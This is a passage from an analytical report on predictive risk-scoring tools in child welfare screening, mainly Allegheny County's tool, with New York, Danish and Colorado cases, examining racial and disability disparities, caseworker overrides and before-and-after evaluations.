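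That conclusion holds for the AUC, but removing the inputs did little to reduce the racial disparity. Among referrals listing at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Without the "ever in" variables, the gap fell from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6, so about nine-tenths of it remained. Dropping jail records matters to the families who have them, but most of the gap probably persisted for the same reason the AUC held steady, which is that the remaining variables contain much of the same information.

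### Disability and the Justice Department

Version 2.1 also used three variables from the county's behavioral health records. One showed whether the child listed as the victim had any behavioral health history, another showed the same for the alleged perpetrator, and the third counted the days since a parent had last used a service. Gerchick and colleagues found people whose records were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health history. Those with the history scored up to 3 points higher, enough to turn a 15 into an 18 and trigger the high-risk rule. Refitting the model without these data again left the AUC almost unchanged.

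The records come from public agencies, so they include therapy that a parent gets through a public program but may omit the same therapy if the parent pays for it privately. The variable therefore reflects income as well as health.

The Associated Press (AP) obtained lists of the variables in Allegheny's tool and several others, and found that Allegheny's had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. It had also used data on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for disabled or elderly people with little money. In January 2023, the AP reported that lawyers in the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division were looking into the tool's effect on families with disabilities. WESA republished the story as *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Several people had filed complaints the previous fall. Two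 sources told the AP that the department's lawyers had urged them to do so.

One complaint concerned the Hackneys, a couple whose daughter entered foster care at eight months after arriving at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The couple and their lawyer, Robin Frank, believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities, according to Youth Today. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that Frank filed or assisted with similar claims for two other families, involving mental health conditions and addiction.

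The Hackneys' case is weak evidence about the tool. A hospital's report of severe malnutrition in a baby would probably have led to an investigation whatever the score, and the county does not show scores to investigators or judges. But the family cannot find out whether the score affected their case, because the AP reported in a 2022 investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, that the county does not tell families or their lawyers the scores.

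The county told the AP that it had sometimes removed disability-related data when it updated the tool. It defended using such data, saying they are "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need more support. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota researcher, objected that such variables measure what people are rather than what they do.

The county's defense depends on whether removal, the outcome the model predicts, is a good measure of danger to the child. If agencies are quicker to remove children from disabled parents than from other parents whose children face the same danger, disability will predict removal even if it doesn't add to the danger. The ACLU's result also casts doubt on the defense, because a variable can be predictive on its own and still add almost nothing to a model with many other variables.

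The Justice Department declined to comment in 2023, and the county said it had not heard from the department. The ABA Journal described the department as considering a formal investigation. In May 2025 The Markup still cited the AP's 2023 report and reported no outcome, so the last documented step is an inquiry, not a finding of discrimination.

### How Allegheny has answered

The AP's 2022 investigation reported a pattern of racial disparity among the children the tool flagged for mandatory investigation. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) made a similar charge in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, based on an algorithm-only comparison that the next section examines. The county has replied in statements to reporters and a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

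| Charge | The county's reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags Black families more often | Racial gaps in screening and removal narrowed after the county adopted it | Whether the scores themselves treat equal danger equally |
| It penalizes disability | Disability data predict removal, and some versions left part of them out | Whether disabled parents lose children more readily at equal risk |
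| It automates old prejudices | Workers make every decision, and the score is a check on their own biases | Whether the label contains the same biases |
| Nobody can see how it reaches a score | The county plans better training and clearer displays for screeners | How a family could check or contest a score |

The reply about narrower gaps concerns the decisions screeners made using the tool, and a later section covers that evidence. The gaps in those decisions can narrow even if the scores are biased, because a biased score may still be less biased than the decisions it replaces, and screeners may ignore it when it seems wrong.

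The county's review does not discuss the ACLU's analysis. Gerchick and colleagues asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. The review does address a separate study in which parents, lawyers and social workers objected to the tool, and the county writes that their concerns "did not appear justified."

The county also argues that critics should compare the tool with the alternatives, especially the risk checklists that workers in most states fill in by hand. It cites a California project, led by people who also built Allegheny's tool, that compared the 7% of children rated riskiest by a model with the 7% rated riskiest by a checklist. In the model's group, 74.9% entered foster care and 33.0% had a substantiated allegation, compared with 50.3% and 12.8% in the checklist's group. This is good evidence that the model predicts agency records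 better, but it doesn't show whether either method is fairer. California later dropped what appears to be the same project. According to The Markup, a state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias.

### New York's internal audit

ACS, New York City's child protection agency, audited its own severe-harm model. The public learned of the results only after The Markup obtained the technical audit through a records request and reported on it in May 2025. The model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. It does not use race, but according to the audit, some inputs, such as geography, may be partial proxies for it. The geographic inputs include the family's borough and community district. The model also uses the number of calls to the agency about a child and their length in minutes.

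The audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups," according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a strongly critical article. The agency attributes this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases." Neither article gives the size of the variation or makes clear which measure varied. This is a serious gap because a difference in the share flagged would call for a different remedy than a difference in false positive rates.

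The agency's explanation is plausible, but its data cannot show how much of the variation each cause explains. The label depends partly on who calls, and people report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, according to The Markup. Some of that difference may reflect greater need and some may reflect closer scrutiny, but the database records both the same way.

ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias." She said that ACS combines current and past data to avoid relying on historical patterns, and that its audits check whether the model makes similar predictions for children with similar backgrounds. That check would miss the bias critics have in mind. If two children face equal danger but neighbors have called about only one of them, their backgrounds differ on paper, so the model can score them differently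 and still pass the audit.

The agency also argued that its model was better than its older criteria, such as whether a child was under one or a caregiver had misused drugs or alcohol. In the audit, the model identified past cases that ended in harm more accurately than those criteria did. As in Allegheny, this comparison measures how well each method predicts the label.

Poverty enters the model more directly. Defector lists inputs on the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management," and whether a parent is unable or unwilling to provide food, clothing, shelter or medical care. The last input does not distinguish a parent who cannot afford groceries from one who withholds them.

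The cutoff is set differently, by staff numbers. ACS can review about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year and takes those with the highest scores, according to *LL35* (2024), New York City's official list of its algorithms. As in Allegheny, each case gets the score of its highest-scoring child. That rule widened the racial gap in Allegheny and may do the same in New York, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

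### A Danish tool that gave babies low scores

The label's effect on the scores is clearer in a Danish case, where the disparity auditors could measure was by age. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) audited Decision Support, a tool inspired by Allegheny's. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring had tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

Its developers trained it on about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015. They labeled a child as maltreated if any of these events followed within 180 days:

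- The child entered placement.
- The authorities received a severe referral, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse, a crime committed by the child, or a parent's substance abuse.
- Social services began a preventive measure, a legal category that runs from practical or financial help and youth clubs to foster care.

It is unclear whether the developers counted every preventive measure as maltreatment. If they did, a teenager who got a place in a youth club was recorded as maltreated.

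The auditors had no access to the training data, but they obtained the formula through a freedom of information request. It uses nine variables to produce a score from 1 to 10, and age has the largest weight. A newborn whose parent has been reported for substance abuse scores 6. A twelve-year-old with one ordinary referral, perhaps for skipping school, scores 7, and a seventeen-year-old with no referrals scores 8.

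The last of these comparisons is slightly unfair because the tool scores children only after a referral, but the problem remains when the referrals match. Under the published formula, a seventeen-year-old with the same substance abuse referral as the newborn would score 10, although the newborn depends far more on the parent. In the trial, a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect scored 1. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating.

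Hansen and colleagues point out that older children have more referrals and placements, and that younger ones may be unable to tell anyone about abuse. The label adds to the age difference because it counts events that don't happen to babies, such as committing a crime or joining a youth club. The auditors suggest that the tool would have relied less on age if its training data had included children with no referrals. That is doubtful, because if events that count toward the label become more common with age across the whole population, adding those children could make age an even stronger predictor.

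The label may also reflect poverty. Municipalities with more poverty tended to begin more preventive measures (a rank correlation of 0.48), and families who can pay for help privately never appear in the records. The auditors could not test the effect on individual scores, but the developers noted that predictions from a newer version were very skewed by social class.

The developers had planned to try the newer version in more municipalities but paused after legal experts questioned whether they could lawfully test it on real cases. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build models for child protection and found that none had gone into full use.

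*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) audits an unnamed country's national model, which uses data on 3.9 million children and is meant to find those whose rights are at risk. The auditors found that the developers considered five candidate labels and chose entry into a program that separates children from their families because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to a violation of rights. Many children suffered severe violations without entering such a program, some because it had no room for them.

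## When and why caseworkers override the score

In Allegheny County, a supervisor makes the final decision on every GPS referral. A fault in the label therefore affects families only to the extent that staff act on the score, and they often override it. An override is a decision that goes against the score or its default recommendation.

### The default rules

Under Version 2, the screen shows "High-Risk Protocol" when a referral meets the rule for investigation by default (a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger), according to Vaithianathan and colleagues. A supervisor who wants to close such a referral must justify the override in writing. The screen shows "Low-Risk Protocol" when a low score and older children trigger a recommendation against investigating. For all other referrals, the screen shows the score on a bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20, and the county makes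 no recommendation. In the developers' data, 4% of referrals met the low-risk rule, and 72% met neither rule.

Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that staff see no number when either protocol applies, so a referral that scores 18 looks the same as one that scores 20. Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one, which makes high scores harder to override. In October 2019 the county extended the low-risk protocol to slightly higher scores and younger children, so more referrals came with a recommendation to close.

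Version 1 had only a high-risk default, which flagged a referral as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's placement score was 18 or higher. Despite the name, the flag made investigation the default but did not require it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### How often staff override the flag

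Four papers have used the county's records to study these decisions, and each allows an estimate of how often staff closed flagged referrals under Version 1. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined the tool's first 17 months in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalyzed that period in a longer paper with the same main title. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) compared experienced and newer screeners in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. A team led by a different Cheng compared staff decisions with the score alone.

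| Study | Period | Flag used | Flagged cases not screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016–December 2017 | As staff saw it | 34% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | August 2016–December 2017 | As later corrected | 23% |
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016–May 2018 | Probably as later corrected | 21% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016–July 2018 | As staff saw it | 37% |

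The rates differ partly because a technical fault sometimes showed staff the wrong flag. The teams also counted differently. Cheng and colleagues treated every child whose referral was not marked "screen out" as screened in, a group that may include families who got only a preliminary visit. Staff probably overrode between a fifth and slightly more than a third of the flags.

Even so, investigation decisions changed after the tool arrived in August 2016. Fogliato and colleagues calculated which earlier referrals would have been flagged. Staff had investigated 65% of those, compared with 77% of referrals that qualified for a flag after the tool arrived. For referrals that did not qualify, the rate fell from 61% to 49%.

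Staff also overrode low scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated around 30% of the cases for which the tool displayed the lowest scores. Before the tool was introduced, staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and closed 27% of the highest-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services website.

The public evidence on later versions is less exact. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that investigations rose substantially among children whom Version 2 placed under the High-Risk Protocol, so staff probably close fewer such referrals than before. But in April 2024 the department still said that supervisors regularly overrode the defaults.

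### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A technical fault created an accidental test of whether staff follow incorrect scores. When a screener ran the tool, some of its database queries returned zeros for families that had records, so the model could treat a parent with several earlier referrals as having none. Some scores were also wrong because people's roles on a referral changed later, for instance when the county named a different alleged perpetrator.

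For each referral, De-Arteaga and colleagues had both the score that staff saw and the score that the model later produced from corrected data. The two differed by more than 5 points in only 10% of cases. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated referrals with the same displayed score equally often, regardless of the corrected score.

Staff did not simply follow the displayed score when a fault had made it too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When a family should have had a flag but lost more than 12 points to the fault, staff investigated as often as when the flag appeared. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. In the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations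 where the score was understated and after 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen flagged and 57% of those that it flagged by mistake, which suggests that they resisted some of the mistaken flags, though there were only 41 of these. After adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, Fogliato and colleagues found that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely, but the result missed their strict threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.02). These investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. Mistaken flags may therefore have led to some investigations that staff would not otherwise have started.

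Screeners could have handled understated scores well without noticing an error. The fault replaced real history with zeros, so the families whose scores were too low were mostly families with records. Screeners could still open those records, and many had learned the job by reading them. They may have investigated because of the history and paid little attention to the score. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that the fault was not random, since a family's characteristics partly predicted the size of the error.

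The test also treats the corrected score as the right answer, although that score still predicts re-referral and placement. It shows that staff can make up for missing inputs, but it cannot show whether they recognize a correctly calculated score that is too high because, for example, neighbors often call about the family. A screener who reads the same records as the model and weighs them similarly would repeat the label's error.

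### Experienced and newer screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff had coped with the fault partly because they had learned to screen without a score. If so, an agency with high turnover would have reason for concern. Cheng and Chouldechova tested the idea on 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, a period that covers most of Version 1 and the first year of Version 2.

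The 76 screeners fell into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners had started later and handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, together handled a quarter of the referrals.

Senior and junior screeners received referrals with similar average scores, but senior screeners' referrals led to an investigation more often at every displayed score. After the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral, their estimates implied that a referral with a score of 13 was about 6 percentage points less likely to lead to an investigation if a junior screener handled it.

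Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score slightly more closely. For each one-point increase in the score, the chance of an investigation rose by 0.8 percentage points with a senior screener and 1.1 with a junior one. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, that adds up to about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones.

Experience made no detectable difference to how well staff compensated for wrong scores. This is reassuring, but Cheng and colleagues watched screeners discuss difficult referrals across their cubicles and take them to supervisors, so newer staff could draw on the judgment of people who had worked without the tool. The result might be different in an office where everyone had trained with a score.

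Cheng and Chouldechova did not judge which group decided better, because they had no reliable record of maltreatment. A gap of 6 points still means that a family's chance of an investigation depends partly on who answers the phone. Senior screeners might have caught danger that others missed, or might have sent investigators to homes that did not need them. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain some of the gap.

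Staff followed the score more closely after February 2019, when, according to this paper, the county fixed the fault. Cheng and colleagues, however, treat scores from 2018 onward as already correct. Among referrals about Black and white children, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points before the fix, depending on the adjustments, and by 1.9 percentage points afterward. The better data may not be the main reason, because Version 2 had come into use only two months earlier, with new default rules and the allegation among its inputs.

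### The racial gap under workers and under the score alone

In an algorithm-only comparison, Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if Version 1 had made the decisions by itself. They assumed that the tool would screen in every referral scoring 15 or more, the range the county's display labeled high-risk, and close the rest. They used corrected scores and left out referrals on which staff had no choice.

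| August 2016–May 2018 | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in under the score alone | 71% | 51% |
| Screened in by staff | 62% | 53% |
| Of children scoring 15–20, share screened out by staff | 31% | 35% |
| Of children scoring 1–14, share screened in by staff | 45% | 40% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the racial disparity in the algorithm's recommendations. Under the score alone, the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. It was 9 points when staff who could see the score made the decisions, and it had been 11 points before the tool was introduced.

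The last two rows, which follow from the paper's published figures, complicate that conclusion. Staff closed a slightly smaller share of Black children's referrals than of white children's when scores were high, and screened in a larger share of Black children when scores were lower. Staff were therefore more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child within each range, yet the overall gap shrank.

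This can happen because frequent overrides shrink any gap in the scores, whatever the reason for them. Let s be the share of a group with high scores, a the share of high-scoring children whom staff screen out, and b the share of lower-scoring children whom they screen in. The group's screen-in rate is then:

(1 − a) × s + b × (1 − s) = b + (1 − a − b) × s

If a and b are the same for both groups, the gap under staff is (1 − a − b) times the gap under the score. Across all children in the study, a was about 33% and b about 42%, so equal treatment within each range would have cut the gap from 20 points to about 5. Deciding every referral at random, with equal odds, would have eliminated the gap. The actual gap of 9 points is therefore not good evidence that staff identified and corrected racial bias.

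The calculation also doesn't prove that staff were biased against Black families, because Black children may have had higher scores within the 15-to-20 range or more serious allegations. Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff screened in referrals about Black children more often at almost every displayed score, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for the referral's details. Those details come from callers, however, and if callers describe Black families more harshly, adjusting for the details would hide the effect of the harsher descriptions.

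### What staff said they were correcting

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Most said they weighed the score against everything else they knew. One screener reviewed a referral about a mother of four whom a friend had accused of using drugs. The screener considered the score of 11 low. But the referral also involved young children, untreated dental problems and an earlier truancy report, and the screener recommended an investigation.

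Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they did not. In one case, a family had many earlier referrals and more than 50 uses of public behavioral health services. The screener correctly predicted a high score (it was 20) but wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody. Five screeners also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white teenager who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never called the hotline.

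These accounts identify real weaknesses in the labels, but staff were sometimes wrong about the tool, and a worker who adjusts for a flaw that the developers have already fixed makes the decision worse. One screener complained that the tool ignored the allegation. This was true of Version 1, but Version 2 had included the allegation for more than two years by then. Another said that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance. Version 2 did not use public benefit records, although its behavioral health data could have had a similar effect.

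The interviews also do little to explain the narrower gap, because they took place three years after the decisions in the table and were about a different version of the tool.

### The reply that the comparison is "purely theoretical"

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, object that the algorithm-only comparison is "purely theoretical" because the tool was not designed to work without human supervision. They are right that the county does not use it that way. No family ever faced a rule that a score of 15 meant an investigation, so the 20-point gap does not measure an effect the tool had on anyone. The size of the gap also depends on the cutoff, and 15 produces the second-widest gap of any cutoff from 10 to 20.

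The finding does not depend on that cutoff, because Cheng and colleagues found a wider gap under the score alone at every cutoff they tried. Fogliato and colleagues reached a similar result when they used the score to select as many referrals as staff had investigated. The score alone would have screened in 66% of referrals involving a Black child and 51% of the others, compared with 62% and 53% in practice. It would also have screened in 65% of referrals from high-poverty neighborhoods and 54% of the rest, while staff screened in 58% and 57%.

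The default rule also makes the comparison more realistic than the reply suggests. Under Version 2, about a quarter of referrals go to an investigator unless a supervisor intervenes, and the ACLU estimates that the share is higher for Black households. For every flagged family, the score determines the outcome unless someone justifies a change in writing. A short-staffed agency could come to rely on the default even if the tool's developers never intended that.

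The reply does refute the stronger claim that the comparison shows the tool made disparities worse. Testing whether it did requires data from before and after the tool was introduced, which the next section examines.

### Present safety or placement within two years

Some overrides happen because the score predicts something other than what staff have to judge. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied the same county and shares several authors with the Cheng study. Workers objected that the score predicts placement in the long term, whereas they have to judge whether a child is safe now.

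One screener told Cheng and colleagues that staff ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds, and whether a parent has a problem with drugs, alcohol or violence. For the two brothers in the earlier example, the immediate concerns would be whether they will eat tonight and whether the house is warm. A screener can't learn either from an estimate of their chance of entering foster care within two years.

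Four screeners and one supervisor also doubted that placement was a good sign of abuse or neglect. One said that most placements follow a conflict in which a teenager refuses to go home to their parents and the police take custody, though the researchers did not check this claim. Another pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts. Seven of the 13 had similar doubts about re-referral, the label that Version 2 had dropped. They described divorced parents reporting each other and second calls unrelated to the first.

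The developers intended the score to take this longer view, though. A screener who is satisfied that a child is safe tonight can still benefit from knowing that children with similar records often enter placement. The score is therefore still useful despite the objection, but the objection changes what an override means. A supervisor who closes a flagged referral may accept the prediction but see nothing that an investigator could act on today.

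The choice of outcome affects how to read comparisons of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff were right for 46.5%. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child entered placement within two years or had a re-referral within two months, and a decision to close as right if neither happened. If a supervisor recognizes a call as part of a custody dispute and closes it, and the same parent calls again three weeks later, the decision counts as a mistake even if the child was never in danger.

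### Inside the meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 referrals. The transcripts record the discussions themselves, whereas decision records show only what staff decided and interviews show how they explain it afterward. The recordings came from a randomized trial, covered in a later section, in which only some teams could see scores. None of the researchers had helped develop the tool.

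The Douglas County Decision Aide also predicts placement within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. At the time, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. Unlike Version 2 in Allegheny, it used no information from the current referral and had no default.

A team of caseworkers spent about 12 minutes on a typical referral. They looked up the family's history, read the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to look at the score only after this first discussion and then consider it in their final decision.

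When the score matched the caseworkers' view, they remarked on it and moved on. They found mid-range scores of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the predicted placement rate for every score, which could have helped them interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

When the score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a referral would score 8. It scored 15, and after a brief discussion of the family's history the caseworker decided to "stick with 8." Others attributed high scores to old problems that the agency had already investigated, or to a parent's drinking. One team closed a referral about possible neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child had some food, had soap to wash with and had eventually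 made it home from school.

Some of these explanations were sound. The tool could not account for a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report. But caseworkers also attributed scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the tool used. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two county agencies, found that workers' views of a tool's usefulness depended partly on its complexity and on how the agency introduced it.

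Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both cases people reconsidered evidence they already had. One team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, the caseworkers reconsidered some cuts on the child that nobody could explain with certainty, and they reversed the decision. Another team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral.

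The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions. They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind, but the sample was too small to establish that. Their estimate is compatible with about 80% higher odds of an investigation at a score of 15 than at a score of 5. The teams also knew that researchers were recording them, and they were using a new tool that the county has since updated.

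The contrast with Allegheny suggests that defaults matter, because a Douglas County team could dismiss a score of 19 without asking permission. But defaults may not be the whole explanation, because during Allegheny's technical fault, staff investigated referrals that should have been flagged about equally often whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool's arrival may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

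### When an override repairs a fault and when it adds one

An override can correct for a fault in the label when the worker knows something about the danger to the child that is not in the records, or knows that a record the model uses is misleading. A supervisor who has just closed an investigation and then gets the same complaint from an anonymous caller knows that the second referral adds little information. A screener who hears that a girl is not getting her prescribed psychiatric medicine may have good reason to investigate despite a Low-Risk Protocol, as one did while Cheng and colleagues were observing.

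In the case of the child in custody, by contrast, the score may have been a fair estimate of risk, but the screener judged that an investigation would achieve nothing. A risk score does not measure the benefit of investigating, even if it is trained on a perfect label.

An override is more likely to add an error when the worker has the same information as the model but gives it less weight. A long history of referrals may reflect nosy neighbors, or it may reflect years of neglect in which no single call seemed serious enough to act on. A worker who dismisses it as "from the past" needs some reason to think the family has changed. The Douglas County teams sometimes had one, such as a parent already in treatment, and sometimes had only a guess about how the tool worked. They explained their decisions after making them, so it is hard to tell corrections from rationalizations.

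The override rate alone cannot distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose that 100 flagged referrals include 40 children in danger, and that supervisors close 30 of the referrals. If their reasons have nothing to do with the danger, they will close about 12 referrals in which a child is in danger and 18 in which nobody is. If they have good information, they might close 3 and 27. The override rate is 30% either way. (These numbers are invented.)

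The Allegheny evidence is strongest for overrides that add an investigation. When staff sent investigators to families whose scores were too low, the investigators often found enough to open a case. The investigators worked for the same agency as the staff who sent them and could read the same family history, but they had also visited the home and did not know the score.

When a supervisor overrides the score and closes a flagged referral, nobody visits the family to check that decision. Neither a later call nor the lack of one shows whether the child was safe. A supervisor could therefore make the same mistake for years without finding out, and a model trained on the county's later records could not reliably detect it either.

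## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments in working agencies

Override rates show how staff respond to a score, but not what they would have decided without it. To estimate that decision, researchers need similar referrals that staff handled without the tool. Most studies use referrals from before the agency adopted the tool. One uses referrals discussed in afternoon meetings in a county whose software could display the score only in the morning.

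### How difference-in-differences works

A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed at the same time. Difference-in-differences reduces this problem by comparing the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose that County X adopts a tool and its screen-in rate falls from 50% to 44%. In County Y, which has no tool, the rate falls from 46% to 43% over the same period. County X's rate fell by 6 percentage points, but County Y's fell by 3, so the estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 3 points. (These numbers are invented.)

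The estimate is right only if the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't check this directly, because County X did adopt the tool, but they can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. That check is not enough if County X also changed another rule in the month it adopted the tool.

Allegheny County's tool scored nearly all General Protective Services referrals from the start, so there is no comparable unscored group. Researchers have therefore compared the change in screen-in rates for Black children with the change for white children. This estimates the tool's effect on the gap between the two groups, not its effect on either group. If the tool had raised both rates by 10 percentage points, the estimate would be zero.

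### The first Allegheny evaluation

The county commissioned two Stanford researchers to evaluate Version 1. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children in GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months, when the software could score a referral only if it found one of the children in county records, and many babies had no such record.

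They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, such as opening a case, or if somebody referred the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to close a referral as accurate if nobody referred the child again in that time.

| Share of children | Before the tool | With Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations counted as accurate: all | 42.9% | 46.6% |
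| White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Closures counted as accurate: all | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| White children | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Black children | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Screened in: all | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| White children | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Black children | 53.1% | 50.3% |

Almost all of the improvement was among white children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that staff made about 24 additional accurate decisions to investigate each month. They also estimate about 11 additional inaccurate closures, roughly two-thirds of them involving Black children, but the increase in inaccurate closures could be due to chance.

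The gain also faded. The researchers used interrupted time series analysis, which projects the earlier monthly trend forward and looks for a break when the tool arrived. The accuracy of investigations jumped by about 10 points and then fell by about 0.5 points a month. It had already been falling by 0.2 points a month before the tool, so the gain over the old trend would have shrunk by nearly half in 16 months. The change in slope was not statistically significant, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

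The first rows of the table show that before the tool, investigations of Black children were more often "accurate." This racial difference is hard to interpret because the measure counts case openings and repeat calls. If investigators open cases on Black families more readily, or neighbors call about them more often, investigations of Black families will look more accurate even when the danger is the same. The difference therefore does not rule out that staff investigated Black families too readily.

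The workload figures also support two different conclusions. The gap in screen-in rates fell from 9.4 points to 7.4. But both groups' rates had been falling before the tool was introduced, more steeply for Black children, and largely stopped falling when it arrived. If the earlier trends had continued without the tool, staff would have investigated fewer Black children than they did with it. That assumption is doubtful, because no decline can continue indefinitely.

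When the county introduced the tool, it also changed its rule on preliminary home visits. It had required them for many referrals involving children under seven, and it lowered that age to under four. The accuracy of closures fell most among children aged four to six, so the new visiting rule may have caused the drop.

### The racial gap in screening and removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, used GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, so their results cover Versions 1 and 2 and the first few months of Version 3, which came into use in July 2019. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child and left out families who already had an open case.

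Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. The researchers also compared referrals with equal scores, adjusting for the allegation, the type of caller and the children's ages. They used Version 3 to recalculate scores back to 2013. In this comparison, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points, or 48%.

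The change was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the 9-point gap fell by about 6 points. This fits the default rule for high scores. The gap across all scores dropped in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but the reduction among high scores lasted.

The steeper earlier decline that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found for Black children weakens this design, because the gap might have narrowed anyway. But Rittenhouse and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the two trends in their longer series. The gap also partly returned, which counts against the idea that it was steadily closing for other reasons.

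For removals, the researchers had a better comparison group in CPS referrals. The county must investigate these whatever their score, so the tool should not affect their outcomes. They measured how the racial gap in removals changed among GPS referrals and subtracted the change among CPS referrals, a calculation called a triple difference. The figures below come from the coefficients of their simplest model, which covers 2015 to 2019.

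| Change in referrals with a removal within three months (percentage points) | Black | White | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS referrals | −1.39 | +0.47 | −1.86 |
| CPS referrals | +0.28 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| GPS change minus CPS change | | | −1.64 |

With further adjustments, the estimated reduction was 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap. It was significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 3.5 points to almost exactly zero. A simpler comparison using only GPS referrals gave a clearly significant reduction of 1.9 points, but it depends on the stronger assumption that removals of Black and white children would have followed parallel trends.

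The opioid crisis, which the researchers say mainly affected white communities, could also explain the narrowing gap. The CPS comparison might not remove its effect, because drug problems feature in far more GPS referrals than CPS referrals. But removals of white children rose by about the same amount in both groups, and the gap narrowed mainly because fewer GPS referrals involving Black children ended in removal.

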